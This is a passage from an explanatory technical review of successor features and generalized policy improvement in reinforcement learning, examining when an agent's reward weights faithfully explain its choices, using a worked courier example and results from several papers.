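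The agent's average return was more than double that of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier transfer method, which did about twice as well as ordinary Q-learning. But the return is only indirect evidence about the weights, because it also depends on the agent comparing its stored policies. When Barreto and colleagues prevented this comparison, the agent eventually did no better than policy reuse, even though it still fitted w in the same way. They also checked the weights more directly by plotting the fitted rewards for three randomly chosen tasks after only 200 steps. They judged the match to be good but gave no figure for the error.

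Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, studied the problem in a 3D room that the agent saw only through first-person images. The room contained televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each task assigned a reward to each type of object. The agent first learned a few base tasks, then faced nine new ones. Its stored policies stayed fixed, so it only had to fit w for each new task. It performed well almost at once, in an environment that normally takes hundreds of millions of steps to master. It also did well on new tasks with negative rewards, though the base tasks had only positive ones. Here too, the researchers measured the reward the agent collected, not how close its weights were to the true ones.

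An agent can perform reasonably well with weights that misdescribe its task. In one variation of the experiment, the base tasks always gave two of the object types the same reward, so no choice of w could favour one type over the other. When the agent was tested on tasks that treated the two types differently, its performance suffered in some cases, but generally not by much. If a task gives a reward of 1 for one type and −1 for the other, and the agent meets both equally often, the best shared weight is 0. A person who read that weight would conclude that neither type mattered.

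### Inferring what another agent wants

The weights can also be inferred from other agents' behaviour. In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) wanted a learner to benefit from the behaviour of other agents, such as nearby drivers, without access to their rewards. They assume that each observed agent has its own ψ and w and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(ψ·w), so higher-valued actions are more likely but not certain.

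Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the learner adjusts each agent's ψ and w to make the actions it observed more probable. In the second, it adjusts each ψ and the features φ, which all the agents share, so that the successor features satisfy their Bellman equation. Filos and colleagues call this inverse temporal-difference learning because the usual method starts from φ and learns ψ.

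They interpret the direction of w as the agent's goal and its length as how greedily the agent pursues that goal. With the courier's weights and predictions, the values of the two roads differ by 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance of taking road a. Doubling both weights raises this to 83%. But an observer who sees the courier take road a on 83% of trips can't tell whether the courier cares more about the outcome or is just more consistent.

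The inferred reward has another ambiguity, which follows from a proof in the paper. Even with perfect data, the method recovers the true reward only up to a scaling factor and an added term F(s) − γF(s₁), where s₁ is the next state and F can be any bounded function of the state. Suppose F is −2 at a depot and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. The inferred reward then includes a bonus of 1.8 for entering the depot and a penalty of 2 for leaving on the next step. Discounted to the moment of entry, these cancel (1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0), so they don't change the best policy. Someone looking at the reward for each step might still conclude that the driver likes depots.

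The method also interprets mistakes as preferences. If a driver takes a rough road because of an outdated map, the model can't represent the false belief, so the weights that fit best imply that the driver doesn't mind rough ground. In FruitBot, a video game in which the player collects fruit, one of the three observed agents chose its actions at random. The formula fits such an agent best when all actions have equal value, for instance with weights of zero. Equal values describe the agent's behaviour well, but a random agent may have no goal for w to describe.

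To test the inferred rewards, Filos and colleagues trained new agents on them and scored these agents relative to agents trained on the true rewards, whose score was set to 1. The new agents scored 0.92 at driving through a roundabout and 0.77 in CoinGrid, a small grid world with coloured coins, but only 0.35 in FruitBot. The full system, which also learned from its own rewards, predicted about 95% of other drivers' actions at the roundabout in data it hadn't trained on, compared with little more than 80% for direct imitation. Good predictions help anticipate a driver, but rewards that differ by the added term predict the same behaviour equally well.

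A learner of this kind holds one set of reward weights, w, for each agent it has watched and another for its own task. An engineer inspecting the system would find several sets of weights, only one of which concerns what the learner itself is pursuing.

### One vector for the policy and another for the task

An agent can also hold two vectors that both concern its own behaviour. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, train one network to predict successor features for many policies. The network takes a vector z that names the policy, usually by giving the weights for which that policy would be best. The task still has its own weights, w, so the value of an action is

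Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

Suppose the courier's network makes the following predictions for road a.

| Policy named by z | Predicted parcels and rough ground | Value if w = (1, −0.2) | Value if w = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.2) | 3 and 4 | 2.2 | −5 |
| (1, −2) | 2 and 1 | 1.8 | 0 |

When z and w match, the courier predicts what would happen if it pursued the task on which it is scored. When they differ, it scores a policy meant for one task using the reward weights of another. This happened when the owner raised the penalty for rough ground, because the courier's predictions were still for the old policy. A person needs both vectors to interpret the value of −5.

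Borsa and colleagues let the agent consider several candidates for z and take the action with the highest value under the current w. If the only candidate is z = w, the network works like an ordinary value function that takes the task as an input. If the candidates are the training tasks, this is the method Barreto and colleagues used in the four rooms. There, the agent kept the old weights of every stored policy alongside those of the current task.

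Correct task weights do not guarantee that any of the available policies suits the task. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that all the base tasks in the 3D room had penalties instead of rewards. Their features would span the same set of tasks, so w could still assign hats a value of 1, but the best policy in each base task would be to stand still. The agent might pick up a hat one move away, because a single action would collect it. It would assign no value to walking towards a hat on the far side of the room, because its predictions are based on standing still after the first step. The weights would describe the task correctly and affect the agent's choices, but it would be wrong to infer from them that the agent would go and fetch hats.

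### Does the agent use its weights?

An engineer can test whether the weights are faithful by changing only the weights and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The robot arm experiment comes close to this test. Barreto and colleagues trained the agent on four of the 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each, and regularly measured its performance on all 12. To test one of the other eight, they moved the 1 in w to the entry for that target. The agent's returns on these eight targets rose during training, although it had no policy specialised for any of them.

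Filos and colleagues tested their learner in CoinGrid before and after changing its reward weights, w, on new tasks where red and green coins could each carry a reward or a penalty. With its old weights, it averaged 0.2 when one colour was good and the other bad, and −0.4 when both were bad. After one episode of each new task, it refitted w by least squares and scored the maximum of 1.0 on all of them. SQIL, an imitation method without separate weights, needed 100 episodes to do as well.

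Both results show that w strongly influences behaviour, but not that each entry acts as a weight. Barreto and colleagues also trained a standard DQN agent on the robot arm, with the target's coordinates as an input. Changing the coordinates can change where that agent moves the arm, but a coordinate isn't a preference. A stricter test would check whether choices change at the points ψ·w predicts. With a weight of 1 for parcels, the courier should switch roads when its weight for rough ground falls below −1. If it switched at −0.3, the weights would affect the choice, but not in the way ψ·w implies. The experiments with the arm and the coins measured total reward, so they don't show whether choices changed at the predicted points.

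The test is harder to interpret if the network also receives the task weights as an input, as when z = w, because changing w then changes the predictions as well as the scores. To separate the two effects, an engineer would have to change the w that multiplies ψ while keeping the input fixed.

An observer who can't alter the agent can compare its weights with its choices instead. Each choice rules out some weights. If the courier takes road a, which has one more parcel and one more unit of rough ground than the alternative, its two weights must add up to more than zero. Many varied choices would narrow the range, and a stored w outside it would suggest that something other than w determined the choices. The observer would have to leave out exploratory moves, which are common during training. In the four rooms, the agent picked a random action 15% of the time.

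The reward weights may also be separate from the policy network, which does not take them as input. In a recent example, Liu and colleagues train a policy to perform well under the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the imperfect training reward. In one version, this worst-case reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they present its weights as a way to interpret the result. For a policy trained with their general method, the traffic weights are 0.01 for speed, 0.02 for acceleration and 0.96 for headway.

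The weights belong to an imaginary opponent that looks for the reward under which the policy does worst, so the high weight on headway marks a possible weakness rather than showing that the agent cares about almost nothing else. The policy is a neural network that chooses actions without using these weights. In the version that trains against weighted sums, the weights affect what the policy learns, but editing them after training would not change its next action.

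Liu and colleagues suggest that designers could use the weights to find and repair flaws in a reward, but they did not test this with users. They also mistakenly write that headway gets the highest weight under every method. For a policy trained with ORPO, an earlier method, the weights are 0.71 for speed and 0.69 for headway. Their calculation also mixes and rescales the features to make the problem easier to solve. A weight for one of these mixtures isn't a weight for headway, even if it appears in headway's position in the list.

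### When the agent learns the features too

Most of the weights discussed so far apply to features with names, but Barreto and colleagues also tested agents in the four rooms that had to learn φ from the rewards in the first 20 tasks. These agents reached good performance sooner than the agent given the four exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the agents more to learn from at each step. This also makes the weights harder to interpret, because a weight on a feature that is active throughout all four rooms lacks the obvious meaning of a weight on "touching an object of class 2".

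Learning everything at once is also difficult because the successor features depend on φ, and the policies built from them determine the data from which the agent learns φ. In the 3D room, Barreto and colleagues found that this circularity made training unstable. They avoided it by using the rewards of the base tasks as the features. This also gives each weight a clear meaning, even though the agent works from pixels. If the first base task rewards only televisions, a first weight of −1 means that the new task penalises televisions. With these features, the successor features become ordinary action values, one for each base task.

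Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, return to learning φ, ψ and w together from pixels. They fit w by regression on the observed rewards and use the error in the action values to train the networks that produce φ and ψ. This procedure doesn't require a feature to match anything a person would name, so a weight of 0.7 means only that the predicted reward rises by 0.7 when the feature rises by 1. Someone still has to find out what makes the feature rise.

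Learned features are sometimes easy to interpret. In CoinGrid, Filos and colleagues mapped their agent's features across the grid and found that one responded mostly to red coins, another to green and a third to yellow. They had used a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, to encourage each feature to capture something different. But the agent had only four features in CoinGrid, a seven-by-seven grid with three colours of coin, compared with 64 in FruitBot, which it played from pixels.

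When φ and w are learned together, a change in w also may not reflect a change in the task. If a feature's scale doubles during training, its weight must halve to predict the same reward, so an observer who compared only the weights might conclude that the agent cares less about that feature. Other changes to the features can change all the weights at once without changing any value. An observer can therefore reliably compare w over time only if φ stays fixed or if they also track how φ has changed.

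## Does the winning policy in generalized policy improvement explain an action?

Even with the right reward weights, an agent's predictions may be based on a policy that suits a different task, as the courier's were after its owner raised the penalty for rough ground. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) reduces this problem by giving the agent a library of base policies, each with its own successor features. The agent uses the current weights to calculate each action's value under every base policy, then takes the action with the highest value. An observer can explain how the agent chose the action by naming the base policy that supplied this value, but that policy may not correctly predict what the agent will do next.

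### The rule and its guarantee

Barreto and colleagues define the GPI policy as

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a)·w is the action value under base policy i. The inner maximum finds the best base policy for each action, and the argmax picks the action with the highest resulting value. Barreto and colleagues prove that if the values are exact, an agent that applies this rule at every step does at least as well as every base policy, from every state.

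The proof starts from the highest value in the library for each action, Qmax(s, a) = maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a). Suppose the agent takes action a, receives r and arrives in s₁. If it then uses GPI, it picks the action b with the highest Qmax, so for every base policy i

r + γ max_b Qmax(s₁, b) ≥ r + γQᵢ(s₁, πᵢ(s₁))

The right-hand side, averaged over the possible next states, is Qᵢ(s, a) by the Bellman equation. Since this holds for every i, using GPI for one step gives a total of at least Qmax(s, a). By the same argument, using it for another step can't lower the total. If the agent uses GPI forever, the total becomes the true value of the GPI policy, so that value is also at least Qmax(s, a).

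If the errors in the learned values are no larger than ε, the agent's true value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best base policy. At γ = 0.9, errors of up to 0.01 can therefore leave the agent's value up to 0.2 below that policy's.

Doing as well as the library is little comfort if the library is poor, so Barreto and colleagues also compare the agent with the best possible policy for the task. If each base policy j is optimal for some weights wⱼ, the agent falls short of the optimum by at most

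2/(1 − γ) × (φmax minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φmax is the greatest length of the feature vector in any one step, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and those of a base task. An agent that has already solved a very similar task is therefore sure to do well. Barreto and colleagues later extended the bound to rewards outside the span, with an extra term for how badly the features fit the reward.

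### Two policies for the courier

The courier now has a second policy, the smooth policy, which crosses less rough ground than its existing one, the parcel policy. Each policy has its own predictions for the two roads.

| Policy and road | Parcels | Rough ground | Value if w = (1, −0.2) | Value if w = (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel policy, road a | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Parcel policy, road b | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
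| Smooth policy, road a | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Smooth policy, road b | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

With a weight of −0.2 on rough ground, the parcel policy wins and the courier takes road a. At −0.5, the smooth policy wins and the courier takes road b. The choice switches at −1/3, where both options are worth 1.67.

One could explain the choice at a rough-ground weight of −0.2 as follows. The courier took road a because taking it and then following the parcel policy is worth 2.2, which is 0.4 more than the best alternative, taking road b and then following the smooth policy. Compared with that alternative, the courier expects one more parcel, worth +1.0, and three more units of rough ground, worth −0.6. It would have taken road b if the weight on rough ground had been below −1/3.

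This explanation has to compare the roads using the best policy for each, because a courier with a library can take road b without having to cross the three units of rough ground that the parcel policy crosses. Using the parcel policy for both roads would give a lead of 0.8 and a switching point of −1, which are the figures for the courier with only one policy and are wrong for a courier with a library.

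The explanation faithfully describes how the courier chose its road. If an engineer raised the smooth policy's prediction for road b from 2 parcels to above 2.4, the courier would switch roads, as the formula implies.

### What the agent does next

The winning value is the return expected if the courier follows the winning policy from then on. But the courier will apply the rule again at the next junction, where a different policy may win. Barreto and colleagues note that Qmax is generally not the value function of any particular policy.

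Suppose another road leads to a bridge that is open half the time. From there, the parcel policy is worth 4 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, while the smooth policy is worth 1 either way. If we ignore discounting and any reward on the road itself, the parcel policy wins for this road with an average value of 2. But the courier will switch to the smooth policy whenever it finds the bridge closed, so its average return is at least 2.5. The value in the explanation is too low, and half the time the courier won't follow the policy named in the explanation.

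If the values are exact, the theorem guarantees that the agent's expected return is at least the winning value, but it doesn't guarantee the predicted amount of each feature. The courier might set out on road a with a prediction of three parcels and four units of rough ground, then switch policies on the way and average 2.5 parcels and one unit of rough ground. This is worth 2.3, slightly more than the 2.2 in the explanation, even though the average number of parcels is lower than predicted.

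Alver and Precup (2021) point out in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* that GPI can take an action that no base policy would take in that state. For example, the agent whose base policies all stood still could pick up a hat one move away. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, tested GPI in Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world where a submarine has to weigh the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. With only three stored policies, GPI reproduced the whole set of policies needed to act optimally under any weighting of treasure and time, so the names of the stored policies would have been a poor guide to where the submarine was going.

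If the explanation has to hold for the whole task, the agent can choose one base policy at the start and keep to it. Alegre and colleagues call this a set max policy. It never does better than GPI, and it did significantly worse in a robot-arm task when the library of base policies was small. Alternatively, the agent could learn successor features for its own GPI behaviour, and these would describe its future correctly. But it would need new experience of every new task, and the main advantage of GPI is that it can act well without any.

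### Close calls and misleading names

When the weight on rough ground is close to −1/3, a small error in the predictions can decide which policy wins. Errors also tend to inflate the winning value, because the highest of many estimates is often one that is too high. Suppose ten base policies are all worth 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the others. The winning estimate then has a 99.9% chance of being too high. Barreto and colleagues warn that an overestimated value may determine the action, so their agent keeps updating the successor features of whichever policy wins. This corrects the overestimates that affect its choices, but a policy whose value is underestimated may never win, so its estimate may never be corrected.

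The name of the winning policy can also mislead, because an engineer will probably name a base policy after the task it learned, and the policy may do other things as well. Alver and Precup trained agents in a 10 × 10 grid containing red and green items. They trained some policies with a reward for one colour and nothing for the other. The successor features of these policies showed that they would pick up items of the other colour too, since they had no reason to avoid them. They trained other policies with a penalty for the second colour, and the predictions of those policies for that colour were close to zero. "Collect green items" describes a policy trained with the penalty well, but it leaves out part of what a policy trained without it does. Where the name and the successor features disagree, the observer should go by the successor features.

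### Choosing the library

The simplest way to build a library is to add policies as new tasks arrive. To save memory, Barreto and colleagues suggest adding one only when the new task's weights are far enough from those of every stored policy.

Alver and Precup looked for a small library of policies that would work for every task. For n features, they trained n policies, each with a positive weight on one feature and negative weights on all the others. They proved that GPI with these policies collects the highest possible total reward for any weights if the world is deterministic, the agent can obtain each feature without the others, and rewards are not discounted. In the grid with coloured items, two such policies did well on all 17 test tasks, and adding up to three more made no difference. The two policies that had learned without penalties failed on tasks that rewarded one colour and penalised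 the other.

Without discounting, a slow route counts as much as a fast one. Alegre and colleagues found that the method performed poorly in a four-room world with discounting, and they attribute the poor performance to this difference.

Alegre and colleagues choose policies for the library by looking for weights like the courier's −1/3. Plotted against the weight on rough ground, each policy's value is a straight line, and the library's best value at any weight is given by the highest line there. They use the term "corner weights" for the points where one line replaces another as the highest. By a theorem from 1988, the gap between the library's best value and the optimum is largest at one of these points. Their algorithm, SFOLS, first learns a policy for each feature on its own. It then repeatedly trains a new policy at the corner weight with the greatest possible improvement, until no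 improvement is possible at any corner weight.

The algorithm can bound the improvement from a new policy before training it. Suppose the parcel policy is optimal when rough ground has a weight of 0, with a value of 3, and the smooth policy is optimal when the weight is −1, with a value of 1. The optimal value can't rise above the straight line between these two points, so at −1/3 it is at most 2.33. The library already achieves 1.67, so a new policy could add at most 0.67. The distance bound of Barreto and colleagues is much looser. At γ = 0.9, with at most one parcel and one unit of rough ground per step, the bound on the shortfall is 9.4.

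Once no corner offers an improvement, the library contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the features, and Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI is then optimal too. A complete library also makes the explanation more accurate. From the starting states, no behaviour can do better than the best base policy, so the winning value is exactly what the agent can expect. However, the agent may still switch between tied policies, and complete libraries are often large. In the four-target robot-arm task, SFOLS needed five rounds of training, while the comparison methods had not matched its performance after 15.

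### Combining skills into chords

The agent can also choose w itself. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) compares an agent's basic skills to the keys of a keyboard and their combinations to chords. Each skill is an option, meaning a policy with a rule for when to stop. The paper argues for combining skills through their cumulants, because other methods lose the intention behind each skill. For example, if one skill steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their steering would send the agent straight into it. A chord instead weights each skill's cumulant, and GPI picks an action that scores well on the weighted sum. The paper demonstrates this on a resource-management problem and a simulated four-legged robot.

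A higher-level policy can learn which weight vector w to use in each state. Alver and Precup had such a policy choose among five weight vectors in a task where the agent had to collect all the items of one type before those of another. No fixed w can express that order. With the two independent policies as its library, the agent eventually performed as well as a standard DQN agent.

In such an agent, w describes what the agent is pursuing at the moment, which may differ from what the task rewards. For example, w may reward green items and penalise red ones only because the agent has to collect the green ones first. The winning base policy and the weights explain the next step, but the reason for those weights lies in the higher-level policy. In Alver and Precup's agent, this policy learned by ordinary Q-learning, so it had only one value for each choice of weights.

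Earlier work with the keyboard used handcrafted skills. Machado and colleagues used skills that the agent discovers from its successor representation, which saves the designer work but means the skills have no names.

### When the world changes

The GPI guarantee assumes that the dynamics stay the same. If a flood closes a bridge that the parcel policy relies on, its prediction stays at three parcels even though that is now wrong, so the policy may keep winning. *Robust Successor Features* extends the distance bound to tasks with different dynamics by adding two terms. The first is small if at least one suitable base task has dynamics close to those of the new task. The second depends on the base task whose dynamics differ most, because any policy in the library can determine the action, so a single outdated policy weakens the guarantee for the entire library.

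The paper also proposes a method that represents the dynamics with a second set of weights, so that the agent can adjust its predictions. The adjustment is exact only for the next step, because the rest of the prediction is still based on the dynamics of the base task. The paper tests the method on a 3 × 4 grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways and receives a small penalty for each step. After training on four combinations of slipperiness and penalty, the agent faced 620 combinations and was given the correct weights for each. On average, it chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for the universal successor features approximators of Borsa and colleagues, which have no separate weights for the dynamics.

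More accurate values did not always lead to better choices. A version trained with a single step penalty had an average value error of 0.263, the largest of the four methods, but chose correctly in 91.3% of states. A version trained with a single level of slipperiness had a smaller error, 0.186, but chose correctly in only 86.8%. An explanation can therefore give inaccurate values even when the agent chooses the correct action.

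### When teammates choose separately

An agent's predictions can also become outdated when its teammates change their behaviour. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zhao and Li (2026) study teams in which each agent applies GPI to its own library. They prove that the team can do worse than every joint policy in the library, even if each agent's reward in any situation depends only on its own action.

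In their example, two agents each choose between actions 0 and 1, twice. Whether their first choices match determines the situation they face in the second round. In the best stored joint policy, agent 1 starts with 0 and agent 2 with 1, and the team earns 287. Agent 1 expects to earn 134 by playing 0, assuming agent 2 will play 1 as in that policy. But agent 2 can earn 175 by playing 0 and only 153 by playing 1, so both play 0. This changes the second round, and agent 1 earns a total of 93. Agent 2 gets its 175, so the team earns 268. A central controller that applied GPI to the pair's joint actions would have earned 321, the maximum possible.

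Agent 1 chose 0 because of the 134, so citing this number is a faithful explanation. But the number depends on what agent 2 used to do, and an agent is no longer guaranteed to earn at least its winning value.

Zhao and Li prove that a team is safe if all its members switch together to the same stored joint policy, but such a team can't give its members different goals. They compared joint switching with separate choices in a pair of agents whose best areas overlapped in a 5 × 5 grid. When the agents could not collide, they earned 38.8 choosing separately and 31.5 switching together. When agents heading for the same cell always collided, they earned 7.1 choosing separately and 31.2 switching together. Outdated predictions may not account for the whole drop with separate choices, because the collision penalty lay outside the span of the features and so was missing from every agent's values.

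Zhao and Li also trained a small network to choose a base policy for each agent using all the values. It scored 38.4 without collisions and 31.2 with them, close to the better of the two rules in each case. But because the network can choose a policy other than the one with the highest value, identifying the highest-valued policy no longer explains the action.

### Do people reuse old policies?

People seem to reuse old solutions in a similar way. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* reports that Tomov and Gershman found evidence in a two-step decision task that people apply learned policies to new situations. In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) also looked for signs of this in the brain. In a scanner, 38 participants played a game in which they chose one of four cities, each containing different numbers of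 three kinds of gem. Gem prices changed from task to task, so the prices correspond to w and the gem counts to the successor features. The best choice was always one of the same two cities in the training tasks, but the other two were slightly better in the test tasks.

Participants still chose one of the two familiar cities on 68.8% of test trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 92.9% of the time. This is how GPI would behave with only the two successful training policies in its library. A habit of repeating earlier choices would not explain why participants picked the more profitable city so often.

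Participants lost very little by reusing a familiar city, since the better one earned only 10 or 20 points less than the best city in every test task. Poor memory may also have contributed to reuse, as participants who remembered the contents of the other two cities less accurately tended to reuse the familiar ones more. On one of the four test tasks, participants split evenly between the familiar city that GPI predicts and the best city overall. Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest that some people may have judged the new prices by their similarity to earlier ones.

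During the test tasks, activity in a visual region and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in choosing actions, contained information about the better familiar city. The signal was weak. In the visual region, the decoder gave this city an average probability of 28.1%, compared with 25% by chance. Participants with a stronger signal there reused the better familiar city more often. The researchers found no trace of the gem counts that GPI would need to compare the cities, but they had trained the gem-count decoder on a different task, which may have made it less sensitive. Each trial involved only one choice, so the study can't show whether people switch between old policies partway through a task, as a GPI agent can.

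## When do features and weights have no single meaning?

The courier's weights mean something to its owner because someone chose to describe each step by the parcels delivered and the rough ground crossed. An agent with different features and weights could make exactly the same choices, but its reasons would look different.

### One choice, two explanations

Take any features φ and mix them with a matrix A whose effect can be undone, which mathematicians call an invertible matrix. The new features are Aφ. If the agent also replaces its weights w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, every step keeps the same reward:

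(Aφ)·(A⁻ᵀw) = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = φ·w

Like w earlier, A is constant and can be factored out of the discounted sum, so the new successor features are Aψ. By the same algebra, (Aψ)·(A⁻ᵀw) = ψ·w, so every action keeps its value under every policy. An agent that takes the action with the highest value, with or without GPI, behaves the same way in both versions.

Suppose the courier's first feature becomes parcels minus rough ground, while the second is still rough ground.

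| | Original features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| φ | parcels; rough ground | parcels minus rough ground; rough ground |
| w | (1, −0.2) | (1, 0.8) |
| ψ(a) | (3, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| ψ(b) | (2, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Values of a and b | 2.2 and 1.4 | 2.2 and 1.4 |
| Sources of road a's lead of 0.8 | +1.0 and −0.2 | 0 and +0.8 |

With the mixed features, the roads tie on the first feature, so road a's whole lead comes from its extra unit of rough ground, and the courier now seems to like rough ground.

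Both breakdowns add up exactly, so both are sound by Lin and colleagues' standard. Each can also be faithful, if the courier computes its values from those numbers. But a person would be wrong to read the 0.8 as the value of rough ground alone. A weight gives the value of one more unit of its feature while the other features stay the same. If parcels minus rough ground stays the same, an extra unit of rough ground must come with an extra parcel, so 0.8 is the value of the two together. Rough ground is defined as before, but its weight has changed sign because the other feature is different.

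Questions about outcomes have the same answer in both versions. Suppose one road has one more unit of rough ground than another and the same number of parcels. In the mixed features, the rougher road is 1 lower on the first feature and 1 higher on the second, a difference worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, as in the original. But a person can only work this out if they know how the features are defined, and nobody writes definitions for features that an agent has learned.

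Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, points out that the values and policies depend only on the span of the features, and uses this freedom to simplify the mathematics by mixing the features until each has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two is 0. An engineer might do the same to the courier's features as routine preprocessing. If the courier delivers a parcel on 62.5% of steps, crosses rough ground on 62.5% and does both on 37.5%, the second feature becomes 1.5 times rough ground minus half of parcels. This feature has a positive weight, +0.1, although it consists mostly of rough ground, which the owner penalises.

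### What can settle the meaning

The simplest solution is for a person to define the features before the agent starts learning. Another is to use the rewards of base tasks as features, as Barreto and colleagues did in the 3D room. They show that if there are at least as many independent base tasks as unknown features, each unknown feature is a weighted sum of the base rewards, so the base rewards can represent the same tasks.

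If the features have no names, an engineer can impose a constraint that most mixtures break. One option is sparsity, which means using as few features as possible for each task. Suppose one of the courier's tasks rewards only parcels, at 1 each, and another penalises only rough ground, at 1 per unit. The weights are (1, 0) and (0, −1) with the original features, and (1, 1) and (0, −1) with the mixed ones. The original features need two non-zero weights and the mixed ones need three, so an engineer using sparsity would choose the original features.

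*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for predicting labels from shared features, which has the same form as predicting rewards from φ. Without a constraint, mixed features fit the data exactly as well as the originals. If there are infinitely many tasks, each depending on few enough features, and their weights vary enough, the sparsest of the perfectly fitting predictors recover the original features up to order and scale. The scale can be negative, so a feature for rough ground might come back multiplied by −2, and nothing would identify it as rough ground.

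Choosing features for sparsity means choosing those that give the tasks few nonzero weights, which may not be the features a person would choose. If a task's reward were +1 per parcel and −1 per unit of rough ground, the mixed features would be chosen, because the task's weights would be (1, 0) on them and (1, −1) on parcels and rough ground. With only one task, the sparsest choice would be the trivial one, in which the reward itself is the only feature.

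Performance may not show whether features are mixed. In a simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, sparse predictors did better with unmixed features when only 5% of the features mattered and there were few examples. With plenty of examples, the difference disappeared.

We could also require that no feature or weight be negative. Parcels minus rough ground breaks this rule, because it equals −1 when the courier crosses rough ground without delivering anything. Parcels plus rough ground obeys it, but a task that rewarded only parcels would then need a weight of −1 on rough ground. In general, if each feature sometimes occurs alone and some task rewards it alone, neither A nor its inverse can contain a negative number, so A can only reorder and rescale the features. However, the rule also forbids penalties, so the engineer would have to replace rough ground with a feature such as smooth ground.

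### When the data do not determine the weights

Weights can be ambiguous even when the features are fixed and named. Suppose the courier has a new owner and fits new weights on a route where every delivery involves exactly one unit of rough ground. On each step φ is either (1, 1), with a reward of 0.8, or (0, 0), with no reward. Any two weights that add to 0.8 fit these data perfectly, including (1, −0.2), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.8). The regression formula from earlier can't be used here because Σφφᵀ has no inverse.

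The choice between roads a and b doesn't distinguish between these weights. Road a has one more parcel and one more unit of rough ground, so it leads by 0.8 with any of them. The owner would see the courier make the right choice whether that lead came from parcels, rough ground or both.

These three candidate sets of weights predict rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 for a parcel delivered on smooth ground, so observing one such delivery would be enough to choose between them. No amount of data could distinguish the two versions in the table, because they make the same predictions in every case.

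Software usually returns an answer anyway. The step-by-step update, started from zero, ends at (0.4, 0.4). A search for the fewest non-zero weights ends at either (0.8, 0) or (0, 0.8). All three answers fit the data equally well, so which one is returned depends on the method. If the features are almost perfectly correlated, the regression has a unique solution, but a little noise can change it a lot. Suppose the data include only one delivery on smooth ground, and its reward is 0.5 too high. The fitted weights are then (1.5, −0.7), which makes rough ground look more than three times as bad as it is.

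A feature that never varies causes a similar problem. If the courier's headlights are always on and the owner charges 0.1 per step for electricity, the regression gives headlights a weight of −0.1. Someone could easily misread this as the owner objecting to headlights. If a second feature also equals 1 on every step, the data determine only the sum of the two weights.

An engineer can detect these problems by computing the eigenvalues of Σφφᵀ, which measure how much the features vary in each direction. When an eigenvalue is near zero, the data barely determine the corresponding combination of weights.

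### Rewards outside the span

In all these cases, some choice of weights reproduces the reward exactly. This fails if the owner also subtracts 0.6 from the reward per unit of noise, which φ doesn't record. Suppose the courier makes its deliveries on smooth, quiet ground, and half of its rough steps are noisy. A rough step then has a reward of −0.2 when it is quiet and −0.8 when it is noisy. Least squares averages the two, so the weights become (1, −0.5). The agent has replaced the true reward with its projection, which is the reward in the span of the features with the smallest average squared error over the data.

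The weights now leave out noise, so the courier has no reason to prefer a quiet rough road to a noisy one. They also exaggerate the owner's dislike of rough ground. The weight on rough ground has fallen below the switching point of −1/3, so a courier with both the parcel policy and the smooth policy takes road b. Only the error left after fitting, here 0.3 on every rough step, shows that something is missing. If an explanation gives the weights without this error, readers can't see how much of the reward the weights fail to capture.

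Barreto and colleagues proved in 2018 that the agent's loss from such an error is limited. If Q* is the best possible value under the true reward r, and Q is the true value of the GPI policy, then the largest gap between them is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward within the span that the agent uses instead, rⱼ is the reward for which base policy j is optimal, and ε is the largest error in the learned values. The double bars stand for the largest difference on any step. The last two terms play the same role as in the earlier bound for tasks within the span.

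The first term is new. If the substitute reward is off by at most 0.3 per step, the value of any policy is off by at most 0.3/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the best policy may be undervalued by that amount and the chosen policy overvalued by the same amount. At γ = 0.9, the courier could therefore lose up to 6, which is more than either road is worth, even with exact values and an optimal policy for the substitute reward.

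If only a tenth of the rough steps were noisy, the fitted weight would be −0.26, close to the true −0.2, but the largest error would rise to 0.54 and the bound to 10.8. This is because the bound depends on the worst step, while least squares depends on the average, so the bound is a poor guide to typical performance. In Barreto and colleagues' 3D room, the agent usually lost little when its features couldn't distinguish two types of object.

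### Ways around the span

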